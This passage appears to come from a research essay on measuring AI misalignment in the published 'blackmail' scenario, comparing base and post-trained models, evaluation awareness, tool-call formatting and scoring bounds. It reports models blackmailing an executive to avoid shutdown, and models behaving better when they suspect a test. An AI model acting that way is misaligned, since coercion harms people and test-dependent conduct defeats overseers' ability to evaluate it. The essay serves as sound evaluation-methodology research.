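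The researcher on the other side agreed that the scenario was unrealistic and called it a stress test. It was designed to show that a model can do something terrible without being told to, despite training meant to prevent that. The model probably does predict what would come next in such a text, perhaps a fictional one, but everything a language model does, including its ordinary work, relies on prediction. Nobody can be sure that it never treats a normal request as fiction. If a story-like context is enough to make it blackmail people, the developer has a problem to fix. The researcher saw the scenario as an early step towards finding the most realistic setting that still produces misbehaviour.

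The critic's experiments show that the rate of a behaviour in one contrived story is weak evidence about ordinary use. The researcher is also right that reading the story as fiction doesn't excuse the behaviour, and real incidents support this. Taraz and colleagues cite a report from the UK AI Security Institute about agents that kept reasoning they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet.

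Only part of the reply applies to a base model. It hasn't been trained to refuse blackmail, so a threat it writes can't show that such training failed. With a base model, the chance that the text reads as fiction is one of the main things to find out.

### The "dramatic story" hypothesis

Kutasov and colleagues say Claude fell back on expectations from pre-training, which is close to the critic's explanation. They add that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and that many of its expectations about AI characters probably come from science fiction.

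To test this, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, then gave it generic chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. The resulting model misbehaved less in the honeypots than one that had only the chat training. The story-trained model can't have known the published scenario, which came out after its pre-training ended.

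The result is good evidence that expectations about AI characters influence the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model reads the inbox as fiction, because the stories could have changed what it expects of AI systems in general, including those in factual documents. To distinguish these explanations, one could train one copy of the model on stories about well-behaved AIs and another on news reports of the same conduct, then test both in an inbox written as a story and in one written as an archive. If genre matters as the hypothesis suggests, the stories should help more in the story inbox and the reports more in the archive.

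### Changing the prompt one piece at a time

Prism, a group of AI agents that Thomson presented in 2026, ran as a case study the automated investigation in which small edits to the prompt made GPT-4.1's blackmail less direct. One agent forms a hypothesis, and others propose edits to the prompt, run the versions and compare the results. In this case, Prism tested two lines that encourage independence. One describes working without the user as a strength, and the other tells the model not to wait for confirmation. Prism ran the model 40 times each with the original prompt, with the two lines removed, and with neutral sentences about the company in their place. The neutral sentences were a control for whether any edit of that length would have the same effect.

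An earlier round had suggested that the lines don't determine whether GPT-4.1 uses the affair. In a second check of 25 transcripts with the lines and 25 without, it used the affair in all 50. Direct threats fell from 80% to 56%, but that difference could be chance in samples this size, so Prism ran the larger comparison to check it.

The Prism result is compatible with the critic's because the passage about goals stayed in all of these prompts. The two investigations also used different models and different versions of the story. Together, the results suggest that some agentic-sounding instructions matter much more than others, and that guessing which ones is unreliable.

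*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) set out to test whether a reasoning method reduces harmful actions in the published scenario, but the models didn't commit the harmful action in the first place. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

### When a post-trained model suspects a test

Claude Opus 4.6 never used the affair in the earlier Prism round, but it may have held back partly in reaction to the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way of translating a model's internal activations into text. One copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation, another tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a run of the blackmail test where Claude declined to blackmail and voiced no suspicion, the explanations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed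 scenario designed to manipulate me."

The explanations showed signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test about destructive coding, although Claude never voiced any suspicion in those runs. They showed such signs for 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic warns that the explanations can invent details, so a single phrase is weak evidence, and recommends relying on recurring themes. The measure responded as expected when researchers edited scenarios to change how realistic they were, which suggests that it is at least partly valid.

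Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random test a higher "this is a test" score than a random ordinary case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge material from 13 benchmarks and found values above 0.75. It treats how often models say unprompted that they suspect a test as a lower bound on their awareness, because models without a reasoning stage say so less than 1% of the time and may still recognise a test.

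A model can also think about graders without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario's story. Evaluation awareness is one kind of metagaming. If Alex thought "a reviewer will probably read this" while going through the inbox, that would also be metagaming, even if Alex believed the company was real.

Post-trained models seem to behave better when they suspect a test. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a FAR.AI talk, removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. A fictional frame can have the opposite effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. Average compliance was 18.0% with no introduction, 12.2% when the models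 were told the situation was real and 13.2% when they were told a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed the average, but it raised compliance in a few mid-sized base models, by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. A scenario that seems fake can therefore raise or lower the rate of harmful behaviour, depending on whether it seems like a story or a test.

### Measurements on base models

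Many studies of evaluation awareness leave out base models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models, all of them instruction-tuned because their chat templates keep the input consistent. Studies that include base models mostly use short questions or harmful requests rather than agent transcripts.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed Olmo 3 through its stages of training. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research, which differed only in whether the text suggested a real user or an evaluation. The average difference in the model's activations gave a direction

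v = (1/16) Σᵢ [ a(real userᵢ) − a(evaluatorᵢ) ]

and they scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along it. Even in the base models, this score separated benchmark questions from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They also had a judge model look for signs of awareness in 3,000 answers at each stage. This is the percentage of answers with any such sign, however weak:

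| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.73 | 3.37 |
| After preference training | 2.50 | 3.83 |
| Final reasoning model | 3.23 | 6.10 |

The base models rarely mentioned tests, but some did so explicitly. The judge rated about 16 of the 32-billion-parameter base model's answers as showing explicit or strategic awareness, compared with two to four at each later stage. These counts are small, and the base model may just have drifted into text about tests.

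The internal score needs some caution because its AUROC comes from the best of many layers, and the benchmark questions differed from users' requests in topic and style. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models and found that instruction tuning improved the detection of tests by 0.05 to 0.17 AUROC within a family, much more than size did. But when they put real requests into benchmark format and tests into casual language, several models that had detected tests well fell to about chance, because they had mostly learned what a benchmark looks like. This is a flaw in the measure for post-trained models, since a text can look like a benchmark without being a test. A base model's predictions depend on what kind of document the text looks like, so for base models this sensitivity to format is close to what we want to measure.

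*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports results from giving OLMo 3 checkpoints 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, eight times each. At the end of pre-training, only about 1.2% of the base model's chains of thought mentioned a possible test. The share of answers in the required reasoning format had risen from 0% to 68% over pre-training, so the model had mostly become better at following the format. Supervised fine-tuning then made the model voice suspicion of a test more often, preference training made it do so less often, and reinforcement learning raised the rate again.

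Much of the rise in suspicion during fine-tuning probably came from imitation. Of the fine-tuning answers that another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for 6,735 safety prompts, 21% already voiced suspicion. A base model whose mid-training included similar reasoning traces could pick up the same habit. Realistic prompts with plenty of context drew the least suspicion from the post-trained checkpoints. This is a reason to render scenarios carefully, although those prompts differed in other ways too.

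None of these studies measured whether a base model treats an inbox as real, as fiction or as a test. A researcher could check by letting the model keep writing emails without a stop string and seeing what kind of document results. If it turns into narration or a discussion of AI safety, the genre is obvious. It could also remain a series of emails and still be a thriller, so the researcher should count how many of the new emails concern the affair or the shutdown. A real archive would soon include emails about unrelated matters, such as a broken lift.

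## How does the rendering distort a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version?

Suppose a researcher runs Alex's inbox on a base model and its post-trained version, and each model threatens Kyle in 40% of the outputs that the harness can parse. If the harness can parse 95% of the post-trained model's outputs but only 50% of the base model's, the measured blackmail rates across all runs are 38% for the post-trained model and 20% for the base model. The post-trained model then looks almost twice as likely to blackmail Kyle, even though the two models have the same blackmail rate among parseable outputs.

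### Bounds on the blackmail rate

Let r be the share of readable outputs and b the blackmail rate among them. The unreadable outputs might contain no threats or nothing but threats, so the true rate lies between

lowest = r × b

highest = r × b + (1 − r)

| Model | Readable outputs | Threats as a share of all runs | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | 95% | 38% | 38% to 43% |
| Base | 50% | 20% | 20% to 70% |

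The base model's true rate could be anywhere from 23 points below the post-trained model's to 32 points above it. More runs won't narrow this range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from sampling.

Leaving out the unreadable outputs would give 40% for both models, but this assumes that threats are as common in those outputs as in the readable ones. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) shows how misleading such exclusions can be. In one condition, 76 of a Qwen model's 80 attempts to select tools ended in an error, and the other four were all correct. Its accuracy was 100% on valid attempts, but the bounds on its accuracy over all 80 attempts are 5% and 100%.

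They score any condition with 70 or more errors as 0%. This is reasonable for deciding whether a product works, though a condition with 69 errors would still be scored on its remaining 11 attempts. In a misalignment test, the same rule would make a model that can't format an email look harmless. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more cautious rule for grading, which happens later. If any call to the grading model fails, the software reports no rate, so a missing grade never counts as good behaviour.

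Reading the failures can also narrow the range. Suppose the base model produced 100 outputs, 50 of them unreadable, and a judge finds that 10 of these are threats with a missing tag, 10 are polite emails with a missing tag, and 30 have drifted to another subject. Together with the 20 threats among the readable outputs, that makes 30 known threats, and the range shrinks to between 30% and 60%. The 30 texts that drifted may contain no decision about Kyle at all, so it is better to report them separately than to guess.

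Researchers have to score both models by the same rule. The judge in the Inspect Evals version reads the whole response, so a threat in a badly formatted email can still count as blackmail. A strict harness would have dropped that email. If a researcher uses the judge for one model and the strict harness for the other, part of the difference between the models' scores will come from the scoring method.

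### A harmless inbox as a control

Nutter and colleagues ran into this problem with what alignment researchers call model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known quirk, such as promoting themselves or putting animal welfare first. Each model learned its quirk from synthetic documents. The researchers either trained the post-trained model on these documents directly or "grafted" the quirk, by training the base model and adding the change in its weights to the post-trained model:

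grafted model = post-trained model + (trained base model − base model)

Badly formatted tool calls confounded the agentic misalignment evaluation for all the model organisms. A harmless test of the same kind was therefore built, in which an office agent reads an inbox of one to three emails and must take exactly one action.

They wrote 22 scenarios by hand and had Claude Opus 5 expand the set to 200. In each, the agent has to send a request to the right person, look up a fact in the inbox, find a meeting time, pick the most urgent message, settle a conflict between two accounts or follow a rule, such as when to refuse a refund. The right action is an email in 167 scenarios and a forwarded message in 33. Each model ran every scenario 20 times with JSON calls and 20 times with XML-style blocks, producing 4,000 outputs per model in each format. For most scenarios, software checked the type of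 action, the recipient and any required words. In the 45 scenarios about rules, a judge model read the message and named the option the agent had chosen.

The prompt tells the agent to put its action in the visible response. If the action appears only in the private reasoning, the test records that the model acted but never counts the action as correct. This keeps a formatting error from being mistaken for a decision to do nothing. A blackmail test needs a similar category for a threat that Alex drafts in its reasoning but never sends. The comparison is fair only if both models have a space for reasoning.

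The table shows the percentage of correct actions for some of the models. The results for models with quirks are averages over four quirks.

| Model | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted quirk | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, quirk trained in directly | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unmodified | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, quirk trained in directly, then more supervised fine-tuning | 87.6 | 81.4 |

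The unmodified Llama model did about equally well in JSON and XML. After training, its score fell by 2.4 points in JSON and 7.9 in XML. Testing only in JSON would therefore have made the training look much less harmful than testing only in XML.

All of these are post-trained models. Nutter and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of less post-training with their own version of Qwen3-14B. They trained the base model on some additional ordinary web text and then on 200,000 instruction examples, a small fraction of what a commercial developer would use. The resulting model chose the correct action in 51.8% of cases across the two formats, compared with about 92% for Qwen's own post-trained release. The paper describes the scoring slightly differently for the two results, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that much of a model's skill with these formats comes from post-training.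 A base model with no post-training would probably do even worse with the same prompt.

### Blackmail rates before and after post-training

Nutter and colleagues also reproduce something rare, a set of blackmail rates from before any instruction tuning. The rates come from an earlier study by Cho and colleagues, who continued the pre-training of Nemotron Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. One copy trained on ordinary text and the other on an equal mix of ordinary text and documents based on a constitution, a statement of the values an AI should have. Both then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues measured the later stages themselves, with 400 samples per model, and added a grafted version. These are the blackmail rates in percent:

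| Model | Before instruction tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 19 | 37 | 45 |
| With constitutional documents | 0 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Ordinary text, constitutional documents grafted on later | – | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the blackmail rate more than doubles after post-training. The model may have become more inclined to blackmail, or it may have learned to write emails that the test could recognise. If half of the outputs were readable before fine-tuning and nearly all afterwards, the blackmail rate among readable outputs would have been about 38% both times. Nutter and colleagues report no tool-call scores from before the fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. A different team also ran each half of the comparison.

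Comparing models at the same stage is safer. Before instruction tuning, the two copies had received the same amount of training, which was similar except for the documents, so the difference between 19% and 0% is probably due more to the documents than to formatting. It would still help to know whether the second copy could send an ordinary email.

After supervised fine-tuning, the grafted model chose the correct action in 64.1% of the harmless XML tasks, and the model trained on ordinary text did so in 65.1%. Their blackmail rates were 1.2% and 37%, respectively. A general inability to write emails can't explain a difference that large. The grafted model might still fail to format emails only when the inbox mentions an affair, but that seems unlikely.

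### JSON, XML and plain words

Outputs in two formats can be about equally good on average and still fail at different rates. *BPMN Assistant* (2025) had models such as GPT-5.1 write diagrams of business processes in JSON and in XML. The average similarity to the correct diagram was 0.72 for JSON and 0.70 for XML, but JSON failed twice and XML failed 11 times.

The largest claimed gains come from writing tool calls in plain language. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced JSON calls with a list in which the model writes YES or NO after the name of every tool. A program runs the chosen tools, and a later step writes the reply. Across ten post-trained models, the share of exactly correct selections rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. Somma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 models and found an increase from 47.4% to 62.3%. The two studies agree fairly well on the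 average gain but much less on individual models. The table gives the gain from the YES/NO list in percentage points.

| Model | Johnson and colleagues | Somma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +16.3 | +20.3 |
| Kimi K2 | more than +50 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12.2 | −33.7 |
| Average of all models | +18.4 | +14.9 |

Both teams used the same scenarios, tool descriptions and user messages. In the second study, the Gemini 2.5 Pro result rests on partial data, but the Kimi K2 result doesn't. The studies probably disagree because of the software around the models (the harness) or changes in what the providers were serving. If a format can raise one model's score by 50 points in one laboratory and not at all in another, the harness could easily account for a 20-point difference between a base model and its post-trained version.

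Besides changing the notation, the list also makes the model decide whether to use each tool, separately from writing the reply. In a blackmail scenario, a line such as "Threaten Kyle – YES/NO" would put the idea of a threat into the document. Both studies come from companies, and neither tested tools that need arguments, such as the text of an email.

*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) isolates the effect of wording better. Small models translated food orders into several structured formats. Two of these had the same structure and almost the same length, and differed only in whether a marker read "+cheese" or "extra cheese". The models were more accurate with the version in words in all ten comparisons. With the full pool of data available, the difference was 7.8 points for a Qwen model and 5.4 for LFM2. Replacing one bracket-heavy notation with another had a smaller effect. A base model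 might benefit even more from ordinary words, since most of its training text is prose, but this is a guess.

### Crossing models with renderings

If each model gets the format that suits it, an email archive for the base model and native tool calls for the post-trained one, the comparison changes the model and the rendering at the same time. A crossed design instead runs both models on both renderings. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of all runs with a readable threat and then the share of readable outputs.

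| Model | Email archive | Native tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 12% (95% readable) | 4% (30% readable) |
| Post-trained | 20% (95% readable) | 36% (98% readable) |

The first and last cells differ by 24 points (12% and 36%), but changing the model accounts for only 8 of those points if the rendering stays the same. The crossed table shows that the post-trained model's rate is 16 points lower in the archive. Someone who ran only the first and last cells might attribute the whole difference to post-training.

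We can learn almost nothing about post-training from the tool-call column, despite the apparent 32-point gap between the models. In that format, 70% of the base model's outputs are unreadable, so its true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 74%. The archive column is more useful. There, the base model's rate is between 12% and 17% and the post-trained model's is between 20% and 25%, a difference of 3 to 13 points before allowing for chance. Chance adds about 10 points of uncertainty either way to the raw difference with 100 runs per cell, and about 5 with 400, which is still more than the smallest possible difference.

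Giving the post-trained model an archive also causes problems. If the researcher leaves out the chat template, the model works outside the format it was trained on. If the archive goes inside a user message, the model may comment on the emails instead of writing the next one. Running the model both ways shows how much of the result depends on the template. Each rendering also needs several wordings, because a single sentence about the output format can change how often a model makes a tool call.

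Every cell should include the harmless control task, and some of the requests in that task should call for an email. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that when users wrote to an agent more formally, the share of office tasks with no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, while unwanted side effects fell from 8.9% to 4.8%. The agent had stopped doing part of its job, so anyone who counted only the side effects might have concluded that formal language made it more careful.

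Other control inboxes should require no email. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) attached tools to some tasks that the model should answer without them. On these tasks, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B differed by 89 percentage points, largely because the Llama model called tools whether or not it needed them. An agent like that would email Kyle whatever the inbox contained. If it threatens him more often than another agent does, this may be partly because it emails him more often.

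*Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) separates decisions from formatting by rescoring outputs in a common form and adding controls that supply only the format. It concludes that several apparent gains in function calling came from a better match with the interface rather than a skill that carries over to other settings. For Alex, the common form could be a sender, a recipient and a message, extracted by the same procedure from an archive, a JSON object or an XML block. The control could be a completed example about a meeting request, which shows how to write an email without mentioning Kyle. If adding that example raises both the base model's share of readable outputs and its blackmail rate, the earlier low rate was at least partly due to formatting.

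*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares JSON calls and Python scripts in a similar way. Both versions use the same task description and the same correct set of calls, and the scoring ignores punctuation and capital letters. A blackmail scenario has no single correct call, so it also needs a judge, which can distort the comparison too. In *Shared SFT Lessons*, a GPT-4.1 grader reported about twice as many murders as it should have in a test where an agent can let someone die, and its errors were uneven across the models. A gap of 8.3 percentage points in one comparison shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both models in the same session. They now use one fixed grader and include a fresh run of a reference model in each batch. A base model's odd prose might confuse a judge more than a post-trained model's, so a person should check a sample from each.

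Developers can also deal with unequal formatting skills by giving both models the same fine-tuning before comparing them. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA did this to find out what mid-training on software tasks had added. It gave the checkpoints from before and after that stage the same supervised fine-tuning on about 33 billion tokens, then tested both as agents. Mid-training made little difference in the harness NVIDIA normally uses. An inbox study could briefly train both models on harmless emails, but the base model would then no longer strictly be a base model, and the training might remove some of the difference the study is meant to measure. Thirty-three billion tokens would certainly be too many. Putting a few examples in the prompt is a milder version of the same idea.

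### Scoring fixed emails by probability

Parse failures disappear if the models don't have to write anything. The researcher can write two replies to Kyle, one polite and one threatening, and measure how probable each model finds them after the same inbox. Nutter and colleagues did this with beliefs. They gave a model openings such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" (Tavoxidine is an invented drug) and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". Longer continuations are less probable simply because they have more tokens, so the researchers used the average probability per token. For a continuation c with |c| tokens after a text x, this is

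P̃(c | x) = P(c | x)^(1/|c|)

For the two emails, the score would be

s = P̃(threat | inbox) / (P̃(threat | inbox) + P̃(polite | inbox))

Suppose the polite email has 40 tokens and a log probability of −80, and the threat has 50 tokens and a log probability of −110. The averages per token are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻²·² ≈ 0.111, so s is about 0.45. This score only compares how well the two prepared texts fit the document, token by token. It doesn't mean that the model would threaten Kyle in 45% of runs. Before the adjustment for length, the polite email was e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times as probable as the threat, and the model would almost never write either email word for word.

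The result therefore depends heavily on how the researcher writes the two emails. A post-trained model may prefer the polite email because it sounds like an assistant, regardless of the threat. The two emails should match as closely as possible in style and length, and the researcher needs many pairs. Some pairs should have an obvious right answer, to check that the method works at all. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings and kept the seven that clearly separated real things from invented ones in both of their main models. "Is X real or imaginary? It is" separated them by 92.3 points in Qwen3-14B, while "In truth, X is" didn't separate them at all. For the inbox, a similar check would use two replies to Ines, one accepting a time when Martin is free and one accepting a time when he is busy. If a rendering doesn't separate these two replies, it isn't ready for the blackmail test.

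The chat template can distort these scores too. On the same questions, two post-trained versions of OLMo 3 gave real things average scores of 94 and 77. The version trained to reason before answering gave the lower score, and Nutter and colleagues suspect that its chat format and thinking tokens were the cause. For that version, they relied only on differences between scores from the same checkpoint.

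The blackmail comparison can follow the same principle. The researcher scores each model on the inbox with the planned shutdown and again on an inbox without it, then compares the two changes:

effect of post-training = (s_shutdown − s_no shutdown) in the post-trained model − (s_shutdown − s_no shutdown) in the base model

For example, the base model might score 0.45 with the shutdown and 0.42 without it, and the post-trained model 0.35 and 0.25. The base model's scores are higher, but the shutdown raises its score by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the post-trained model. Post-training would then have increased the shutdown's effect by 0.07. If the format or the wording of the threat lowers a model's score by the same amount in both inboxes, that reduction cancels out.
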